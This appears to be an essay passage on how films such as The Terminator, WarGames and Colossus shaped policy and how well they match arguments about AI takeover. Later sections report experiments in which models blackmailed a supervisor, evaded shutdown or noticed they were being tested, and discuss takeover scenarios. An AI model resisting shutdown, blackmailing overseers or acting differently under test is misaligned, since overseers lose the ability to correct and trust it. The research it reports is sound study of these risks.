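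In the 1980s, Congress came closest to addressing the other warning in *WarGames* during a dispute over Reagan's space weapons. These would have had only minutes to hit a rising missile, so their designers had a strong reason to let computers fire them. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 because he didn't trust the software to be reliable. Two years later, Congress barred funding for any such system that could fire without a human decision, but the rule covered defensive weapons, not nuclear missiles like those in the film. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, nearly forty years after the film came out, the Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

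### The asteroid films

Astronomers who warned that an asteroid might hit the Earth used to face what they called the "giggle factor". David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film consultants, told MEL Magazine that the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* hoped to reduce it. Both 1998 films are about attempts to stop a collision with the Earth. Kirby thinks that people took the danger more seriously afterwards and that the films led to public hearings. He calls this kind of influence "the WarGames Effect".

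The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar account in a podcast interview quoted by skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord recalls that people saw a comet hit Jupiter, then two films drew wide attention, and astronomers got political support around the same time. He calls the result a success story in getting politicians to act.

But Congress acted before the films came out:

| Date | What happened |
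|---|---|
| 1990 | Congress asks NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids |
| January 1992 | NASA's *Spaceguard Survey* proposes a network of search telescopes |
| March 1993 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on the danger |
| July 1994 | More than 20 fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and a House committee tells NASA to plan a ten-year search |
| March 1998 | Astronomers announce that an asteroid could hit in 2028, then withdraw the warning |
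| May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens, and NASA commits itself to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years |
| July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens, and NASA sets up an office to coordinate the search |
| 2005 | Congress requires NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres wide by 2020 |

The films can't explain the 1993 hearing or the 1994 instructions. The comet is a much better explanation for the instructions, because the House committee voted during the week it hit Jupiter. People with small telescopes could see dark scars on the planet, some as wide as the Earth, so nobody could say that such collisions happened only in films.

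Ord is right that political support grew around the time of the films, but wrong that they were the first asteroid films. *Meteor* came out in 1979 and prompted no comparable programme. The 1998 films may have made it easier for NASA to adopt its ten-year goal, but NASA did so within two weeks of the first film's opening, so it had probably been planning the goal already. The false alarm in March had also put asteroids back in the news. The legal requirement came in 2005, too late to attribute to the films with much confidence.

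Astronomers took the name "Spaceguard" for their search for dangerous asteroids from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, the co-writer of *2001*, and Congress still listened to them.

### Films about war, weather and disease

*The Day After* (1983), a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, drew about 100 million American viewers, far more than *WarGames*. Yet surveys taken around the broadcast found little change in viewers' opinions on nuclear policy. *The Apocalypse Will Be Televised*, a Georgia State University study of nuclear war on 1980s television, argues that such programmes probably confused viewers by mixing fact with fiction.

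Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy. Weinberg, a former aide, denies that any film changed Reagan's thinking about nuclear weapons and says Reagan had formed his views long before. Weinberg's loyalty to Reagan gave him some reason to play down Hollywood's influence, but the diary entry is consistent with his account.

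The best survey evidence concerns *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change brings on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on the environment, surveyed Americans soon after its release. Of those who had seen it, 49% said it made them more worried about global warming and 1% said it made them less worried, though viewers may be poor judges of what changed their minds. Only about a tenth of American adults had seen the film, so it hardly affected national opinion.

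For a British study published in 2006, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned people before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Viewers became more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe that it would cause extreme events. They also had difficulty separating the science from the drama.

People who worry about AI attribute this effect to *The Terminator*, which they think left its audience more anxious but less convinced. A film can evidently do this, at least briefly. It is unclear whether films about AI do, because most people in 2004 had already heard plenty about climate change from other sources and could compare the climate film with what they had heard.

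The film also didn't obviously change policy. A bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions won 43 votes in the US Senate in October 2003, and a revised version won only 38 in June 2005. The revised bill lost some supporters because it included subsidies for nuclear power, so the drop in votes doesn't necessarily mean the film did any harm.

A film can be more useful once a disaster has started. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, said that *Contagion* (2011) had taught him to expect a scramble for vaccines and had influenced his decision to order plenty. His account calls for some caution because he was describing his own foresight. The film had also been out for nine years when the pandemic began, and most governments still weren't ready.

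### Terminators in the Pentagon

American defence officials have mentioned *The Terminator* to explain why they take military AI seriously. Reynolds (2023) gives several examples in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", asking what would happen when a machine that could kill was also guided by AI. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

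Neither man used the film to dismiss the danger. But Work's remark was about falling behind in an arms race, so people could easily use it to argue for building such weapons. Reynolds worries that comparisons like this encourage the belief that developing technology faster will make a country safer.

The comparisons may also draw attention away from how armies actually use AI. Reynolds points to software that sorts intelligence and helps officers choose targets, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven. The company Palantir claimed that its software, which involves no humanoid robots, was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine.

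General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, had the opposite problem. He told Congress that "absent somebody getting to play with AI, it's science fiction", and that people needed to see the technology working before they would believe in it. This is perhaps the clearest example of a defence official complaining that AI's association with fiction made it hard to take seriously, but Shanahan wanted people to believe in AI's usefulness, not its dangers.

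These quotations show that officials use science fiction to talk about military AI, but not that it changed what they thought. The Pentagon issued a policy on human judgement over autonomous weapons in 2012, four years before Selva's remark. He may have picked a familiar name for a problem his colleagues were already working on.

### Why officials acted on some warnings

Officials were most willing to act when an expert they trusted confirmed the danger. Reagan might have dropped his question if Vessey had replied that the plot was nonsense. Ware had been warning about intruders since 1967, but his correct warnings weren't enough until the film gave the president a reason to ask about the danger and Latham was in a position to answer.

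Real events probably mattered more than films. Glickman's subcommittee could question a teenage hacker, and astronomers could point to the marks on Jupiter. Having a remedy also helped. The NSA could propose security rules, and NASA could search the sky with telescopes. In 1984, an official who believed that a machine might someday outwit everyone would have had no comparable programme to approve.

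Expert support, real events and a suitable agency still don't guarantee action. Governments had all three for pandemics, including a real event in the 2003 SARS outbreak, and still prepared badly. Cost and timing also matter. A telescope survey is cheap and threatens nobody's business, while cutting greenhouse gas emissions affects most of the economy. A few cases aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributes, especially since people tend to remember *WarGames* because it had an effect and forget the films that had none.

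Officials can take a danger seriously even when it resembles something in a film. But when Reagan asked about hackers in 1983, he got a clear answer partly because the NSA already knew how to break into computers. If he had watched *The Terminator* the following year and asked whether a machine could seize control, the answer would have depended on whom he asked. Computer scientists had disagreed about the risk when Michie polled them in the early 1970s, and nobody had yet built a machine that could settle the question.

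## Do the films misstate the worry, and should those who hold it disown them?

The machines in these four films mostly do not hate humanity, though people who explain the fear of machine takeover often complain that film machines do. The plots depart from the takeover argument in other ways, such as the humanoid robot in *The Terminator* and the fights that people win.

| Feature | Which films have it | Does the takeover argument need it? |
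|---|---|---|
| A machine that hates people | None of the four, judging by the dialogue | No, because a misaligned goal is enough |
| A machine that wakes up and becomes conscious | Clearly only the sequel *Terminator 2* | No, because a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything |
| Humanoid bodies | *The Terminator* | No, because a machine could act through computers, weapons or people |
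| A single machine in charge | All four, though Colossus merges with its Soviet counterpart | No, because many systems could gain control between them |
| A sudden loss of control | All four, most abruptly *The Terminator* | No, because people could also lose control over decades |
| A fight that people can win | *2001*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, but not *Colossus* | No, and a superintelligence would make victory unlikely |

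The argument doesn't depend on any of these features, but they can mislead viewers into thinking that the danger does. Someone who believes that only an armed robot could threaten humanity will worry less after learning that robots still have trouble keeping their balance.

### Do the machines hate people?

On the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, the host Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, whether the danger was real. Piper replied that science fiction in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of such stories will find the danger ridiculous. In a 2018 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines "a cartoon fear". Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible expected computer chips to develop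 a desire to be nasty for no reason. He was tired of journalists who put the Terminator on every article about the subject.

A year after Piper's interview, skluug (2022) quoted both conversations in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* and pointed out that Skynet has no such hatred. Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, which skluug considers an example of instrumental convergence.

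The dialogue supports skluug's point about hatred. In the 1984 film, Reese explains the extermination only by saying that Skynet saw everyone as a threat. In a draft of the screenplay posted by Movie script stuff, he also warns Sarah that the Terminator feels no pity, remorse or fear. He is describing the robot rather than Skynet, but a killer without emotions hardly suggests hatred. Even the attempt on Sarah's life is strategic, since Skynet expects killing her to win the war, according to Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*.

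In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's motive is self-defence. The robot in the film explains the missile launch as a calculated way to eliminate Skynet's enemies at home, though Filmsite calls it "retaliation", which sounds like revenge.

Skluug's argument about instrumental convergence is weaker. Survival is an instrumental goal only if the machine wants to survive in order to achieve something else, and neither film reveals what Skynet wants to achieve. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, an article for his newsletter Slow Boring, Yglesias (2022) reads the two films much as the BBC does, attributing Skynet's actions to a misapplied instruction in the original and to self-defence in the sequel. A misapplied instruction would be a misaligned goal, since killing people would be the goal itself. Self-defence is instrumental convergence if, as Yglesias writes, Skynet can't achieve its goals when it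 is dead, but he had to add those goals himself.

Many people remember hatred in the films even if the dialogue contains none. Skluug suspects that they are confusing *The Terminator* with *The Matrix* (1999), in which a machine makes an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague. The images may also have contributed. The screenplay for *Terminator 2*, quoted by Rhizome, opens on a burnt tricycle beside the tiny skull of its owner, which a metal foot then crushes "like china". The robot gains nothing by doing this, so it is understandable that viewers see contempt.

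HAL and Colossus fit the argument better than Skynet because each has a stated goal. In the dialogue posted by the University of Illinois, HAL refuses to let Bowman back in so that it can stay switched on and complete the mission. But its pleading while Bowman disconnects it, which the USC essay describes, suggests that it may also want to live for its own sake.

Of the four films, Colossus best matches the worry. In the speech reproduced in *Overview — Colossus* (2019), the president tells the world that the computer "has no emotions. Knows no fear, no hate." Its purpose is to prevent war, and Strange Horizons explains that it seeks absolute power because it can't guarantee peace without controlling the people who start wars. In its final broadcast, Colossus claims that it had to destroy thousands of people to establish control and prevent the deaths of millions later. It also designs a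 more powerful successor and wants the island of Crete as the site. It doesn't hate the 500,000 people who live there, but it leaves humans to work out what to do with them.

The islanders' predicament is close to the fear many researchers now describe. Nate Soares of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own strange purposes, "and we die as a side effect." Skynet, by contrast, sets out to kill everyone. Either could happen without malice, since a machine might remove people who could stop it or use up what they need to live. But a viewer who knows only Skynet may think a machine has to regard people as enemies before it can endanger them.

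### What the films get wrong

*Terminator 2* gives the exact minute at which Skynet becomes self-aware, as if that were when it became dangerous. The takeover argument doesn't depend on such a moment, because a machine with a badly chosen goal and enough ability could resist its makers without experiencing anything. An NDTV article about Skynet and modern AI quotes a monk, Swami Sarvapriyananda, on the difference between ability and feeling. He says the chess computer Deep Blue could beat a grandmaster without feeling anything, while a mouse feels pain when a cat catches it but can't play chess.

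Journalists still confuse what AI can do with whether it is conscious. NDTV reports that Nick Bostrom thinks AI agents have attained humanlike consciousness for all practical purposes. But in the words it quotes, he says only that models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. That ability could help a machine avoid correction, whether or not it was conscious.

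The humanoid robot also misleads people into thinking that a dangerous AI needs a body. *AI risk summary published in "The Conversation"* says the real risks "in no way resemble" the popular image of the Terminator, because Schwarzenegger's character has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence. That describes the robot fairly but leaves out Skynet, the computer system that starts a nuclear war before it has any use for robots. Yglesias makes this point against a BBC article that reassured readers that AI was a long way from controlling a body.

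Some readers of Skluug's essay objected that people who picture androids will look for danger in the wrong place, and may think they can make AI safe by avoiding the mistakes film characters make. Skluug later accepted that robots were the essay's most glaring omission.

Time travel is easier to set aside. Skluug grants that it is unrealistic and a major reason why serious people scorn *The Terminator*. But someone who asks whether AI risk is like the film is presumably asking whether machines might exterminate humanity, so the time travel doesn't make the comparison false.

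A better objection is that the films leave out superintelligence. Skluug concedes that the war in *The Terminator* is a broadly fair fight in which the machines never do anything particularly clever. Skynet does invent time travel, but it still loses to guerrillas. Skluug replies that a superintelligence would make the real danger "worse than Terminator", and that there would be no film if the humans didn't stand a chance.

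This doesn't quite answer the objection. The last step of the takeover argument is that a more capable machine may succeed in resisting people. In *The Terminator*, people fight back against a machine that has already destroyed most of civilisation, and they are about to win. Bowman disconnects HAL by himself, with hand tools. A viewer could therefore accept the rest of the argument and still expect people to win. Of the four films, only *Colossus* would discourage this hope.

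### Slower ways to lose control

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two ways of losing control in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). One of them, which he called "going out with a whimper", is unlike any of the four films. Machines become very good at pursuing what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but less good at pursuing what people want, such as less crime. Institutions come to rely on these systems until people can no longer steer them. Nobody has to fight a machine, and people may not be able to name a day when they lost control.

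In Christiano's other scenario, "going out with a bang", AI systems seek influence because it helps them reach their goals. A breakdown in society then leaves them able to take over. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote about both scenarios for *Vox* under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. In a reply quoted by skluug, Christiano called this a mistake, since he had used control of the military as a central example. He added that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

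So a writer who cited Christiano's essay to reject the comparison with *The Terminator* was right only about the half describing the whimper. The bang still differs from the film in one respect, because Christiano imagined many systems instead of one. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was also closer to this than to Skynet, since about 700 agents took part. The best comparison for the whimper is probably *WALL-E*, which the Center for AI Safety uses as an example of complete dependence on machines.

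### Have real systems resisted shutdown?

Researchers have tested resistance to shutdown more directly than any other part of these plots. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which its model Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The parallel with *2001* is quite close, since HAL learned of the plan to disconnect it by reading lips, although HAL responded with murder rather than blackmail.

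Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models resist shutdown in settings without such drama. In tests that NDTV dates to May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model evaded shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. In a larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, which Thorstad describes, 13 leading models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

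The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they explained that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and it dropped to 2% only when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers the less alarming explanation that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. Google's researchers ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on their model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was to request the problem that would trigger the shutdown.

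| What the researchers told Gemini | How often it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown took priority over everything else, and how to carry it out | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The last version should have provoked a survival instinct if Gemini had a strong one. The model also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished its task. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. Google's researchers concluded that the original behaviour was better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of machines pursuing their own goals. But they didn't claim their instructions would always work, and they allowed that models might have a mild preference for surviving.

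Gemini may also have detected that it was being tested. In a third of the runs where it received no warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among the much smaller number of failures after a warning, the share was 89%. A machine that treats the situation as a game may behave differently when the shutdown is real, although the WOPR illustrates how this confusion can be dangerous too.

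One reader commented under Google's post that the results still fit instrumental convergence. He argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is treating survival as useful for its task, and that clear instructions merely outweigh that reason. He doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a more capable system might find. Another commenter replied that trying to finish one task is much narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment was evidence only of the first.

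The first reader is right that the incentive doesn't require a survival instinct. Russell's coffee robot doesn't have one. In that example, a clear instruction acts like a penalty for tampering, larger than the benefit. The tests suggest such a penalty is fairly easy to impose on current models in a simple case. They can't show whether it would still be easy with a superintelligence doing a long and complicated job.

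Thorstad has further doubts about using Palisade's study as evidence of catastrophic risk. He notes that no model in it could cause significant harm and that it was a single study of a single task. He also attributes the problem largely to Grok 4, since most of the 13 models rarely resisted. That is true of the tests with clear instructions, but the most capable models often resisted without such instructions, which is less reassuring.

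He also questions the theory behind the tests. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, so it may not choose to survive just because survival would serve one of them. Many goals would also suffer in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Colossus has no such conflict, because it treats preventing war as a reason to override everything else. Single-minded machines are convenient for screenwriters and for people making the simpler versions of the takeover argument.

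The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more exact result, which Thorstad explains. It concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or press it. If the agent meets six conditions and prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that does care about tampering. Thorstad compares the problem to a dog that drops something disgusting when its owner asks, even though it would still rather eat it.

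The tests have therefore reproduced something like HAL's behaviour, in which a machine evades shutdown to finish its job. They haven't shown a machine hating people or becoming conscious. Unlike HAL, the machines tested usually stopped resisting when people gave them clearer orders.

### Can stories make models misbehave?

Films and other stories about rogue machines might also affect real systems, because language models learn from text that contains them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained fairly small models from scratch on different collections of text, then asked them to choose between a safe and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Filtering out most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL, lowered the figure to 31%.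 Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%, but made no difference on a second set of questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Little of this can be attributed to films, because the filter also removed factual writing about AI, and the synthetic documents included research papers and news articles as well as fiction. Training the models afterwards to be helpful and safe also weakened the effects, and the model trained on extra documents about misbehaviour ended up slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text. The experiment suggests that developers would gain more by adding examples of well-behaved AI than by removing villains such as HAL.

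### Should people disown the films?

People who disown the films mostly want to keep the attention of researchers and officials. This is reasonable, since experts such as Matthew Green do use the films as a put-down. A forum commenter on skluug's essay pointed out that busy people decide very quickly whether an idea deserves their time. Engineers and policy staff might conclude that a film caused the speaker's worry. On this view, a speaker can honestly stress the many differences between the worry and the films.

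Skluug argued that people who hold the worry shouldn't disown the films. Denying a resemblance because it is inconvenient is dishonest, he wrote, and it also doesn't work. If a speaker says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners will think they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something. Skluug later withdrew part of the charge of dishonesty, accepting that whether one thing is "like" another is largely a matter of judgement. The practical argument is stronger. People find the plot of *The Terminator* silly partly because a machine exterminates humanity, and a warning about extinction by machines has to include that.

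Piper had proposed the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison. The comparison suggests a business that profits from a harmful product, which is a fair worry about AI companies. But it gives listeners no idea how a machine could take control, and skluug doubted that it would make them picture anything.

Yglesias admitted that he had only skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and thought most people would never read it. He suggested that a safety researcher asked the question at a party should answer "Basically!", then explain that the worry is about Skynet turning on the people it should defend, not about androids with shotguns. He also liked the films' politics. Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying one company's research, but in *Terminator 3* (2003) Skynet arrives anyway. Yglesias thought this was realistic, because rival militaries will keep developing AI,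 and a country that banned it would only give another the lead.

One of his arguments is poor. He noticed that AI researchers who aren't worried dislike the Terminator films, and took this as good evidence that worried researchers should embrace them. But a comparison can annoy people because it is effective or because it is misleading, and their annoyance doesn't show which. He was more careful about the value of publicity in general, and conceded that he didn't know how much public understanding of the problem mattered.

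Skluug and the critics disagree largely because they have different audiences in mind. Skluug was thinking of voters, whose support governments would need before spending heavily on AI safety, while the critics were thinking of professionals. One forum reader who had explained AI risk to people said that thinking of the Terminator usually didn't seem to make the danger less plausible to them, and made it feel more real. The survey experiments also suggest that such imagery does little harm with the general public, since the phrase "killer robots" barely changed average opinion. There is no comparable evidence about engineers or officials, so the critics could still be right about them. Another reader sensibly proposed testing different messages on focus groups instead of arguing from intuition.

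A speaker asked about the films can accurately say that a machine might resist people because they threaten its goal, as in *Terminator 2*, and that the androids, the sudden awakening and the hopeful ending are there for dramatic effect. If the speaker can choose the film, *Colossus* is a better example, although far fewer listeners will have seen it.
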